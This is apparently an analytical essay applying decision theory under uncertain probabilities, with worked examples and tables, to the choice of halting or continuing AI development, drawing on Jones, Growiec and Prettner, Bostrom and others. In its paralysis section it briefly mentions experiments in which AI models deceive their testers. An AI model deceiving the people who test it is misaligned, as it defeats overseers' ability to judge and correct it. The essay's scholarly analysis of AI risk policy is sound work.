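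The half-scale programme is better than halting when the probability of catastrophe is below 7.3%, and better than continuing in full when it is above 10.9%. No single alternative is better than the half-scale programme at every probability, so maximality permits it. But at each probability some alternative is better, so it is not E-admissible.

Troffaes uses a similar case to argue for E-admissibility. A coin toss between continuing and halting has an expected utility of 5 − 55*p*, which is 1 more than that of the half-scale programme whatever the value of *p*. If the government is willing to toss a coin, maximality therefore rejects the half-scale programme, as E-admissibility does. The two rules agree in general once the chooser can mix her options in any proportion. A government that refuses to decide by lottery can still choose the half-scale programme under maximality. The example again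 assumes that the loss shrinks with the scale.

The stockpiles are worth building only if the probability of catastrophe is above 28.6%, which is far above the range, so continuing without them is better at every probability in it. Interval dominance permits building them anyway, because it compares one option's best case with another's worst case, which occur at different probabilities. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast maxmin expected utility, maximality and E-admissibility, all of which, unlike interval dominance, reject an option when another is better under every probability. Troffaes points out that interval dominance is still useful as a quick first filter, since it never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep.

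Someone who follows maxmin expected utility can also choose an option that E-admissibility forbids. Troffaes imagines a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A fourth option pays 2.35 for certain. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 2.4 or more, so the certain payment is never best. But the lowest expected value of each bet is below 2.35, so someone following maxmin expected utility takes the certain payment.

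Someone who finds that choice too timid has a reason to prefer E-admissibility, which permits an option only if at least one credible probability would justify it. However, this rule leaves more options permitted. Some critics find it too permissive and see its lack of guidance as a form of paralysis.

### Keeping to the status quo

Bewley handles unranked options with an inertia assumption, under which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in her set.

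The government departs from the status quo only if the alternative is better across the whole range. If continuing is the status quo, it continues, because halting would lose 9.45 at 0.5%. If halting is the status quo, it stays halted, because continuing would lose 6.5 at 15%. Its choice therefore depends on the status quo, even though the evidence, the values and the rule are the same in both cases.

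The order in which evidence arrives can also matter. Suppose a government is continuing when alarming test results move its range to between 10% and 30%, so it halts. The results then turn out to be faulty, and the range returns to 0.5% to 15%. The government stays halted, although it was willing to continue on the same evidence before the tests. It would resume only if new evidence brought the upper end below 9.1%.

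Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He accepts that choosing an option the chooser cannot rank against the status quo would be equally rational. Inertia protects against haphazard switching between unranked options, which could otherwise leave someone back where they started, but with a loss. It also keeps people from constantly changing their plans. Bewley thinks it may explain some economic behaviour, such as investors' reluctance to take up new ventures whose odds they cannot judge.

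### What is the status quo for AI?

Bewley identifies the status quo with planned behaviour, meaning whatever the person was going to do before a new option appeared. A laboratory that has bought its chips and scheduled its next training runs plans to continue. But if a laboratory had committed itself to stop once its models reached a certain level of ability, its planned behaviour at that point would be to halt, and it would need a case for continuing that held under every probability. The status quo can therefore differ between decision makers who face the same risk, and a government that has never made a plan for AI may have no status quo.

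One could instead define the status quo as the current state of the world, in which the systems that continued development would produce do not yet exist. Bewley also describes inertia as accepting a lottery only if one prefers accepting it to rejecting it, and each new generation of AI can look like a lottery. On this reading, halting is the default. An opponent can reply that a global halt is untried too. "Carrying on with the research programme" may describe the same act as "building a more powerful system", but it makes the act sound like the status quo rather than a departure from it.

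The justification for inertia is also narrower than either side of this argument needs. Bewley's strictest version applies to surprises, meaning options the chooser had given zero probability. A halt to AI hardly qualifies, since an open letter signed by Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in 2023.

Ignoring a foreseeable option can be a mistake, as Bewley shows with an example about insurance. A woman borrows against an uncertain future income, and there is a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance against that income being low. If she ignores this chance when she borrows, then when the offer comes, buying the insurance will not be better than refusing it under every probability, so she will refuse it out of inertia. But a plan to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it became available would have been better under every probability, however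 small the chance of an offer.

A government that keeps going because it never planned for a halt may have made the same mistake. Bewley offers a looser version of inertia for people who cannot plan for everything, but he concedes that rational behaviour becomes ambiguous in that case.

Wang and Gilboa (2019), in *Rational status quo*, try to base the default on evidence. Their decision maker considers several theories, including the theory that her current choice is best, and keeps that choice as long as this theory fits the cases she has seen better than its rivals do. Years of AI development without human extinction fit the theory that continuing is best and the theory that the danger begins only with more capable systems equally well, so they do little to support one over the other.

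The irreversibility of extinction is a reason to assign it a larger loss in the decision table, or to place a value on being able to decide later. Once the table includes those values, also using irreversibility to make halting the default would count it twice.

### Precaution as a second step

Another way to choose among permitted options is to pick the most cautious one. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, arrives at a rule of this kind after examining stronger forms of precaution. One of the hard questions he mentions is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or delay large improvements in millions of lives.

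The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other plausible principles of choice. Critics replied that his proofs assumed a chooser who could compare every probability and every value, whereas precaution is meant for people who cannot. Stewart therefore drops these assumptions and supposes only that any list of options includes at least one that is acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, because their values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale ranks them.

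Under the first principle Stewart tests, the option more likely to end in catastrophe is unacceptable, and if two options are equally likely to, both are acceptable. Suppose one development plan has a 4% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing everyone, while another has a 1% chance of killing a million and a 4% chance of killing everyone. Each has a 5% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under the principle. But if moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves an option, only the first plan is acceptable. A defender of precaution could avoid this conflict by giving up the part of the principle about equal chances, and Stewart notes that some might want to.

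His second principle is weaker and leaves that part out. It applies when each option has exactly one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither has a negligible chance of happening. It then rejects an option if its catastrophe is sufficiently more likely than the other's. Stewart gives a short proof that this contradicts a modest claim about trade-offs. The claim is that there is at least one pair of options, with the same possible outcomes, in which the riskier option is acceptable. The principle forbids exactly this, so anyone who keeps it must reject even this weak claim and say that no improvement in the chances of the good outcomes could ever justify such an increase in risk.

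The contradiction concerns pairs of options that could both end in catastrophe, so it does not refute the case for halting in the AI table, where halting has no catastrophic outcome. A real halt probably could end in catastrophe, since it would leave the risks from war, pandemics and any developer who ignored it. Someone who defended a real halt by this principle would then have to say that no trade-off was acceptable.

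Stewart instead proposes considering trade-offs first and precaution second. The chooser keeps only the E-admissible options, then applies maxmin expected utility to them. In Troffaes's coin example, this rule removes the certain payment and selects the bet that pays 3 or 2. In the running example, halting and continuing are both E-admissible, and maxmin expected utility then selects halting.

With only two options, however, the first step never affects the result, because maxmin expected utility would not choose an option that the other beats under every probability. For a choice between halting and continuing, Stewart's rule therefore gives the same answer as maxmin expected utility and depends just as heavily on the upper end of the range.

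Stewart also discusses the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, who reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility second. If the range narrowed to between 0.5% and 8%, their order would still seem to favour halting, while Stewart's would favour continuing.

Values can be imprecise as well as probabilities. E-admissibility then permits an option if it is best under some combination of probability and utilities that the chooser considers reasonable. If the loss from a catastrophe could be anything from 50 to 1,000 on the table's scale, the halting threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 16.7%. When the loss was 100, narrowing the probability range to 0.5% to 8% settled the choice. It no longer does, because halting is best if the probability is 8% and the loss is 1,000. Better forecasts alone may not settle the choice if people also disagree about how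 much human survival is worth.

### Are we clueless about the long run?

The AI table treats success and catastrophe as final outcomes, but each would have further consequences for a very long time. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare acts by all their consequences. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds. This changes which children they conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do.

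Greaves rejects the idea that such effects fade like ripples on a pond. They probably do not cancel out either. If 10,000 effects each add or subtract 1 at random, the total will be about 80 away from zero on average. But she argues that they can cancel in expectation. The helper has no more reason to expect a particular unforeseen effect from helping than from walking on, so she can assign it the same probability either way and base her decision on the effects she can foresee. This reasoning uses a form of the principle of insufficient reason, which Greaves thinks is far less troublesome in such cases than its critics suppose.

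She accepts that we may really be clueless in more complex cases, where that kind of reasoning does not apply. Halting AI appears to be one of them. A halt could give researchers time to learn how to control powerful systems, but it could also let a less careful country take the lead or delay a technology that would protect humanity from another disaster. These arguments are specific, and nothing guarantees that they balance.

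Mogensen (2020) applies maximality to this problem in *Maximal cluelessness*. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their resources. If an act's indirect effects matter most and nobody can estimate them, maximality may permit acts that effective altruists would rank well below others. He concludes that no compelling decision theory supports their usual priorities while giving due weight to both the long-run future and the depth of our uncertainty.

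His argument implies that a better estimate of the risk from AI might not be enough to rank halting against continuing. If evidence narrowed the probability of catastrophe to between 0.5% and 2%, continuing would be worth between 7.8 and 9.45 in the AI table. But if later effects, which the table leaves out, could make continuing up to 20 units better or worse, its total value would range from −12.2 to 29.45, and maximality would again permit both options.

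DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, makes a more sweeping argument, based on what he calls unawareness. We can describe many possible futures only roughly, and there are others we have not thought of at all. His first premise is that an impartial altruist can justify preferring one act to another only by expecting that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better. The second is that when our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect this. The third is that our understanding is that coarse for every pair of acts. He concludes that impartial concern for all consequences never justifies preferring one act to another, and he applies this to work on AI safety too.

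DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown consequences cancel out just because they could go either way. Not knowing their net direction is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering a new consequence of halting would also change our beliefs about what else we might have missed, and we have no reason to expect these changes to keep the balance exact. Similarly, he objects to a precise best guess because nothing in the evidence favours it over many other figures, not because committing to a number is uncomfortable.

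The third premise is the most vulnerable. People face unforeseen possibilities in ordinary decisions too, and nobody concludes that they are clueless about whether to look before crossing a road. DiGiovanni argues that we become clueless when the comparison between options starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday problems don't reach that point because we understand how they work and have often solved similar ones. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to him, objects that it is unclear where that point is. The lack of cases comparable to AI supports DiGiovanni, but it justifies suspending judgement only about those effects of a halt that we understand as poorly as he says.

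### Deciding on nearer effects or other grounds

A government does not have to base its decision on every consequence until the end of time. DiGiovanni discusses setting aside the consequences about which we are clueless and acting on the rest. He notes that anyone who accepts this as an impartial justification should arguably prioritize nearer-term causes.

Extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive would kill all of them, so it would still count as a near-term effect. Setting aside the distant future leaves both options in the table, although it may change their values. If leaving out future generations halved the loss from catastrophe to 50 and did not affect the gain from success, the halting threshold would rise to 16.7%. That is above the whole range of probabilities, so E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance would all permit only continuing. If the gain halved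 as well, the threshold would stay at 9.1% and the rules would still permit both options. The reply can settle the choice only if the loss and the gain depend on the distant future to different degrees.

Other reasons do not depend on total consequences. DiGiovanni stresses that being clueless about the impartial good does not make every choice pointless, because honesty, compassion and other values can still guide action. A government might halt AI development because it thinks developers have no right to expose people to a risk of death without their consent. It might let development continue because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Neither reason requires a forecast of the far future, but a government that accepts both must still decide which is stronger.

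## When do these rules halt AI and expected utility does not?

In the running example, expected utility continues and maxmin expected utility halts, because the halting threshold of 9.1% lies between the best estimate of 5% and the top of the range, 15%. The two rules disagree in this way exactly when

best estimate < *G*/(*G* + *L*) < top of the range.

Both rules halt if the threshold is below the best estimate, and both continue if it is above the top of the range. The opposite disagreement, where expected utility halts and maxmin expected utility continues, cannot occur in this table because the best estimate cannot exceed the top of the range. It can occur only when halting is also dangerous.

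### Every rule at three sets of stakes

The next table applies each rule to the stakes used so far and to two alternatives, with the same best estimate and range. In the first alternative, the loss from catastrophe is 10,000, a figure that someone might use if they count the future generations that extinction would prevent, and the threshold is 0.1%. In the second, the gain and the loss are both 100, and the threshold is 50%.

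| Rule | Gain 10, loss 100 | Gain 10, loss 10,000 | Gain 100, loss 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 5% | continue | halt | continue |
| Equal probabilities, two states | halt | halt | tie |
| Equal probabilities, twelve states | continue | halt | continue |
| Break-even analysis | no answer | halt | continue |
| Maximin | halt | halt | halt |
| Hurwicz's rule, applied to outcomes | halt if α > 9.1% | halt if α > 0.1% | halt if α > 50% |
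| Maxmin expected utility | halt | halt | continue |
| Ellsberg's rule | halt if ρ < 0.59 | halt | continue |
| Alpha-maxmin | halt if α > 0.59 | halt | continue |
| Smooth model (weights 0.69 and 0.31) | halt if *a* > 0.153 | halt | continue |
| Hansen and Sargent's rule | halt if θ < 93 | halt | halt if θ < 34 |
| Minimax regret over states | halt | halt | tie |
| Minimax regret over the range | continue | halt | continue |
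| Minimax expected regret | halt | halt | continue |
| Weighted regret (0.5% end has weight 1) | halt if the weight on 15% > 0.66 | halt | continue |
| Bewley's rule with inertia | keep the status quo | halt | continue |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | permit both | halt | continue |
| Stewart's two-step rule | halt | halt | continue |

With a loss of 10,000, continuing is worth −40 even at 0.5%, the most favourable probability in the range. A minister who wanted to continue would have to dispute the stakes or the range, because the only rule in the table that allows continuing is Hurwicz's with almost no weight on the worst outcome.

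If the gain and loss are both 100, continuing has an expected value of at least 70 at every probability in the range, so the rules that consider only those probabilities all continue. Maximin still halts, because −100 is worse than 0. Minimax regret over states ties, because halting by mistake and continuing by mistake both cost 100. Hansen and Sargent's chooser can also halt, since her imagined opponent may choose a probability outside the range. But she switches to halting only when she distrusts her model so much that the opponent raises the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 95%.

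### How bad does the catastrophe have to be?

With only two options and halting worth 0, many of these rules amount to comparing the threshold with a single number. The table below gives this number for several rules, and the loss above which each rule halts if the gain stays at 10.

| Rule | Acts as if the probability were | Halts if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 100% | 0 |
| Minimax regret over states | 50% | 10 |
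| Maxmin expected utility | 15% | 57 |
| Minimax expected regret | 13.1% | 66 |
| Minimax regret over the range; alpha-maxmin with equal weights | 7.75% | 119 |
| Expected utility | 5% | 190 |
| Bewley's rule, if continuing is the status quo | 0.5% | 1,990 |

Expected utility and maxmin expected utility disagree only if the loss is between 57 and 190. The two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 3.4, which is the odds of catastrophe at the top of the range divided by the odds at the best estimate:

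(0.15/0.85) ÷ (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.35.

For this decision, switching from expected utility to maxmin expected utility therefore has the same effect as keeping expected utility and treating the catastrophe as 3.35 times as bad. The factor would be 4.4 if a government used the AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament as its best estimate and their upper quartile as the top of its range, and 2.6 if it used the superforecasters' forecasts in the same way.

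People who disagree about the value of future generations can easily differ by more than that. If one puts the loss at 100 and another at 10,000, they differ by a factor of 100. With ranges like these, two ministers who argue about which decision rule to use may disagree even more about the size of the loss.

That is not true of every range. Suppose a government adopted the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as its best estimate but could not rule out the 25% that the concerned participants gave in the study Lohn cites. The factor would then be about 87. It grows without limit as the top of the range approaches 100%, so the choice of rule matters most when the evidence does little to rule out high probabilities.

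### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

The losses and gains used so far are invented. Several economists have tried to derive such figures from how people value money and years of life, and some of their models imply that AI should not be developed, even under expected utility. These results usually come from risk aversion, which is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion.

A risk-averse person prefers $50 for certain to a coin toss for $100 whose odds she knows exactly. Under expected utility, she chooses this way because the second $50 is worth less to her than the first, so the utilities already include her attitude to risk. Risk aversion therefore changes the entries in the AI table, which moves the halting threshold. Ambiguity aversion instead changes the probability that the chooser compares with that threshold.

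If researchers established that the probability of catastrophe was exactly 5%, a government that had halted AI because it saw little value in extra wealth would stay halted. One that had halted out of ambiguity aversion would resume development, because the worst probability it had to consider would fall from 15% to 5%.

### What faster growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that a journal published in 2024. In his main model, AI kills everyone at once with some probability, and otherwise raises growth for good. Extinction has a utility of zero. The planner should adopt AI if the risk is below

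1 − *U*(no AI)/*U*(AI),

where each *U* is the total discounted utility of everyone's future. This is the halting threshold in different notation. The gain *G* is *U*(AI) − *U*(no AI), and the loss *L* is *U*(no AI), the future that people would have had without AI.

Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it, and that 1% of people die each year. He discounts the future at 1% a year in addition to mortality. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on US figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. The last assumption is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

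If γ is 2, an average American today has a utility of 6 a year on the model's scale, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Total utility over the discounted future is 325 with ordinary growth and about 341.7 with 10% growth. The gain from AI is therefore 16.7 and the loss from extinction is 325, which makes the threshold 4.9%. If AI made everyone infinitely rich immediately, which Jones calls a singularity, total utility would be 350 and the threshold would rise only to 7.1%.

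His thresholds for other cases are as follows. In the columns with halved mortality, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, halved mortality | Singularity | Singularity, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

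Longer life raises the thresholds so much because the ceiling does not limit its value. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, halving mortality increases the gain from 16.7 to about 133.

Jones compares these thresholds with a single probability and has no ambiguity in his model, but we can apply the running example's best estimate of 5% and upper bound of 15% to all twelve. Eight of the thresholds are above 15%, so expected utility and maxmin expected utility both continue. Three are below 5%, so both halt. Only the 7.1% threshold is between the two probabilities, so expected utility continues and maxmin expected utility halts. In the other eleven cases, a government would make the same decision under either rule, and that decision depends on how much people value wealth and whether AI would lengthen their lives.

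Giving more weight to the future does not always favour halting either. In the singularity case with γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the threshold from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would also live longer. The loss of 10,000 in the earlier table is based on the assumption that counting future generations increases only what extinction destroys, but in this model it can also increase what AI would provide.

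### Where a small difference in risk decides

The choice of rule matters much more in Jones's simpler model. Society chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of use raises consumption by 10% and adds a risk of extinction. It is best to stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That value starts at six and rises as people get richer.

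With log utility and a risk of 1% a year, the stopping point is ten, so society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich, and accepts a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a risk of 2% a year, the stopping point is five, which is less than six, so society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures and thinks our uncertainty surely includes both.

Suppose a planner with log utility knows only that the yearly risk is either 1% or 2%. If the planner follows maxmin expected utility, they assume the risk is 2% and never start the AI. An expected-utility maximiser who considers the two risks equally likely would run it for about seven and a half years. Ambiguity aversion alone accounts for the halt, even though the two possible risks differ only by a factor of two.

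In the model, people with the same utility function can also disagree. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to someone with average American consumption, but only two and a half to someone with half as much. At a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would leave the AI off and the poorer person would turn it on. They disagree because the poorer person gains more from growth, not because either is more afraid of unknown odds.

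This model favours AI by assuming that consumption does not grow at all when the AI is off, so part of the planner's benefit from taking the risk is ordinary growth. A follow-up post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds 2% growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. The largest resulting change in the best period of use is from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer starts using AI.

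### A threshold below almost every forecast

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result with the same type of utility function. They assume that AI which can do all economically valuable work would raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, and they discount the future at 3%. With log utility, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% when risk aversion is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% when it is 2.

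A threshold of 0.28% is below the whole range in the running example and below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Even the median superforecaster, from the less worried group in the 2022 tournament, would therefore halt. Growiec and Prettner decline to make their own forecast and do not need to decide whose is right. Like Jones, they are in effect doing a break-even analysis, and with a threshold this low it favors halting on almost anyone's forecast.

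Their limit is so much lower than his mainly because they take a year of life to be worth much more. Risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation, since Jones gets 4.9% with the higher value of 2. In their model, utility is zero at a minimum level of consumption, and they do not report how far above this minimum people are today. Working backwards from their limits puts current consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, whichever level of risk aversion one starts from. When risk aversion is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

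If we instead set today's consumption at 16 times the minimum, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and the limit rises from 0.28% to about 16%. That is above the whole range in the running example, so maxmin expected utility would also recommend continuing. The paper finds its conclusions robust across many growth and discount rates, but they are much more sensitive to the value of life. It also warns that it is unclear whether people's attitudes to ordinary changes in consumption are any guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

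Their planner's decision also depends on when the danger comes. With risk aversion of 1.5, she would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. If the risk instead kept growing as people became richer, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, she would never develop AI.

### Refusing a good bet without any ambiguity

Fear of losing income can also lead people to halt AI. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a household can block AI development by giving up 1% of its consumption forever. If it does not, there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total consumption by half, but it may also shift income from the household to the owners of AI companies. There is a 70% chance that the household's consumption more than doubles and a 30% chance that it falls by a quarter. With a risk aversion of 10, far higher than in the other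 models, the household blocks AI.

All these probabilities are known, so ambiguity has nothing to do with the result. The household refuses because it is very risk averse and cannot insure itself, since shares in many AI companies are not for sale. If it could buy those shares, it would consume 50% more after the leap in either case and would let development go ahead.

The paper warrants more caution than the others. AI agents wrote nearly all of it from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In a preface, Chen writes that the formal version of this result is incorrect and holds only without the risk of extinction. The model also treats extinction oddly, because it assigns negative utility to every life and zero to extinction, so the household would consider extinction an improvement.

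The basic argument also holds in a simpler case. Suppose the household faces the leap once, with no extinction and no cost of blocking AI. It has a 70% chance of multiplying its consumption by 2.14 and a 30% chance of multiplying it by 0.75. On average its consumption rises by about 72%, but it refuses the leap if its risk aversion is above about 5. A government that halted AI for this reason could change its mind if it found a way to compensate the losers. Better forecasts would not change the decision, because the household already knows the odds.

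### Ambiguity aversion can also mean doing less for safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed, so his result is not an argument for or against halting. But it shows that the two kinds of aversion can have opposite effects. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his baseline, the risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years.

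He does not claim to know these numbers, so he also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In each simulation, however, the planner knows the true values before she chooses, while a real planner has to choose one level of spending without knowing them.

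If the planner averages over the ranges, as expected utility requires, she spends a substantial amount. If she follows maxmin expected utility, she spends nothing, because the ranges include the possibility that money cannot reduce the risk at all. In that worst case, the risk stays at 2% however much she spends, so any spending is wasted. A government that follows this rule would therefore refuse to fund safety work, just as it refused to build the shelters against foreign AI.

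Growiec and Prettner find that expected utility can justify very large safety spending even where it favours developing AI. With log utility and 30% growth, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, although she would accept that risk if she could not reduce it.

### When only people alive today count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses expected utility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue for accepting much greater risks. He compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die if nothing changes. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions it is best to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause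 briefly.

Jones's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose people now alive can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 800 with it, and every year counts equally. The threshold is then 1 − 40/800, or 95%. If each extra year is worth less, so that a life's value is the square root of its length, the threshold is still about 78%. Bostrom's models also include diminishing value of this kind. Risk aversion has much less effect here than in the models of economic growth because the possible gain in years of life is so large.

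The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the focus on people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, he notes that some of Bostrom's cases favour an immediate launch even when the probability of doom is 95%, and that Bostrom's earlier work made the far future central. Bostrom still cares about the far future. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and explains that he postponed an analysis based on humanity's long-term survival.

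Including future people could reverse the result. In the example with 40 and 800 years, success gives each person now alive 760 more years. The threshold falls below 5% if the loss from extinction is more than 19 times that gain, or 14,440 years per person now alive. Each of them would lose 40 years of their own life, so the other 14,400 would have to come from the lives of future people. A human future of normal length could easily contain that many years. This calculation assumes that AI does nothing for those future people and that a halt would keep them safe. In a passage that Clark (2026) reproduces in *Import AI 445*, Bostrom rejects the idea of a "risk-free baseline" and describes the choice as one between risky trajectories.

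## Do these rules lead to paralysis?

Bostrom's point that no option is free of risk is also an old complaint about cautious decision rules. Critics say that anyone who followed such a rule consistently could never do anything. They have had different faults in mind: that the rule forbids any activity with a conceivable disaster, that it forbids the precautions as well, that it ignores what they cost, or that its demands contradict each other. (Rules for imprecise probabilities can also fail to rank the options, but they then permit both instead of forbidding both.)

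### Far-fetched disasters

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known example in a 1975 critique of Rawls. A New Yorker has two job offers. One is tedious and badly paid but close to home, and the other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly there, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so under the rule she should stay in New York however safe the flight is. Harsanyi thought someone who consistently followed the rule could not even cross a street.

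Maximin halts AI in the running example for the same reason. A critic could describe how almost any other technology might lead to extinction. Halting AI might also lead to extinction, for example if an asteroid struck that only a far more capable AI could have deflected. If every conceivable disaster counts, both options have a worst case of −100, and maximin doesn't favor either.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended a limited form of maximin in 2006, compares only realistic outcomes. This rules out the asteroid story but not Harsanyi's own example, because planes do crash. A defender of maximin has to answer that example by pointing out that maximin is meant for cases where the odds are unknown, and accident rates for flights are known.

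The test of credibility also needs a threshold. Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as credible if its probability is at least 1%, and then applies maximin. At 0.9% it ignores the catastrophe and continues, and at 1.1% it halts, although the expected utility of continuing has only fallen from 9.0 to 8.8. The AI experts' median forecast of 3% in the 2022 tournament would lead to a halt, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would not. If the threshold were 0.3%, both would lead to a halt. A government that has no credible probabilities can't apply a threshold precisely, so it would rely on a rough judgement of what is realistic.

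The answer can also depend on how the analyst groups the threats. A 1.5% risk from AI might consist of 0.5% from engineered pandemics, 0.5% from war and 0.5% from systems that nobody can control. Each is below a 1% threshold, but their total is above it. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar difficulty in defining a catastrophe. A train accident that killed 155 people was a catastrophe for Austria, but few would call the 552 deaths on its roads that year a catastrophe. Yet if a higher speed limit caused 155 extra road deaths, one could treat them as a single outcome of the policy and call that a catastrophe too.

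Someone has to judge which threats are realistic. Developers have an interest in calling a threat unrealistic, and people who campaign for a halt have the opposite interest. Lohn's distinction between Belief and Plausibility suggests counting a threat only if some evidence directly supports it, a standard that neither side could easily bend. Experiments in which models deceive their testers would help make a threat from AI credible, but the fact that nobody has disproved a disaster would not. The standard doesn't settle how strong the evidence has to be, and it excludes any harm that nobody has yet imagined, since nobody could have looked for evidence of it.

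Harsanyi's objection applies much less to rules that use a probability range. If the top of the range were one in a million, the worst-case expected utility of continuing would be about 9.9999, and a government using maxmin expected utility would continue. The objection regains its force only if nobody can defend an upper limit on the probability. A disaster that no one has studied may have no agreed probability, and a government that will not rule out a 10% chance of it has to halt under maxmin expected utility, just as it would under maximin.

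### When halting can also end in catastrophe

The AI table gives halting a utility of 0 in both states, as if halting carried no risk. One risk is that if a single laboratory or country halts, a less careful one could take the lead. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes the commercial pressure against slowing down. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first.

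Alexander supports a worldwide pause as the best plan, but he opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, summarises the argument before attacking it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures without one, where it helps if the leading companies take the danger seriously. If the people who care most about safety stop work to promote a pause, and the pause fails, he argues, everyone is worse off. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

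The two of them disagree partly about how likely others are to follow. Suppose a careful laboratory would build a system with the running example's risk of 0.5% to 15%. If it stops, a rival will build a similar system with a risk of up to 20%. In the worst case, the careful laboratory's system has an expected value of −6.5 and the rival's has −12. If stopping has a known chance of bringing about a general halt, maxmin expected utility recommends stopping only when that chance is above 46%. If the chance is uncertain, the rule uses the lowest credible figure, so it recommends carrying on when the laboratory can't rule out being ignored.

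Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In a comment under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the essay's author predicts that a pause will not get enough international backing. Governments would then have to choose between pausing with too small a coalition and not pausing at all.

A halt can also come too late. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He wants to pause progress on the most advanced AI algorithms until security and safety research have caught up. But he worries that if developers built very powerful systems and then delayed using them, the systems or the techniques behind them would leak or be stolen. This is mainly an objection to stopping after the dangerous systems exist. At his 50%, continuing is worth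 −45 in the AI table, so continuing would be better only if the halt itself had more than a 45% chance of ending in catastrophe.

A halt could also leave humanity less protected against other dangers, which was one of Cowen's reasons for continuing. For example, it could prevent people from building an AI that would have stopped a pandemic.

Under maximin, the probability of these dangers doesn't matter. If halting could credibly lead to −100, the two options have the same worst outcome and the rule ranks them equally. One natural way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 10 for continuing and 0 for halting, so the refined rule recommends continuing. Minimax regret over states also now recommends continuing. In the new state where AI would have gone well but halting ends in catastrophe, halting has a regret of 110, while the largest regret of continuing is still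 100.

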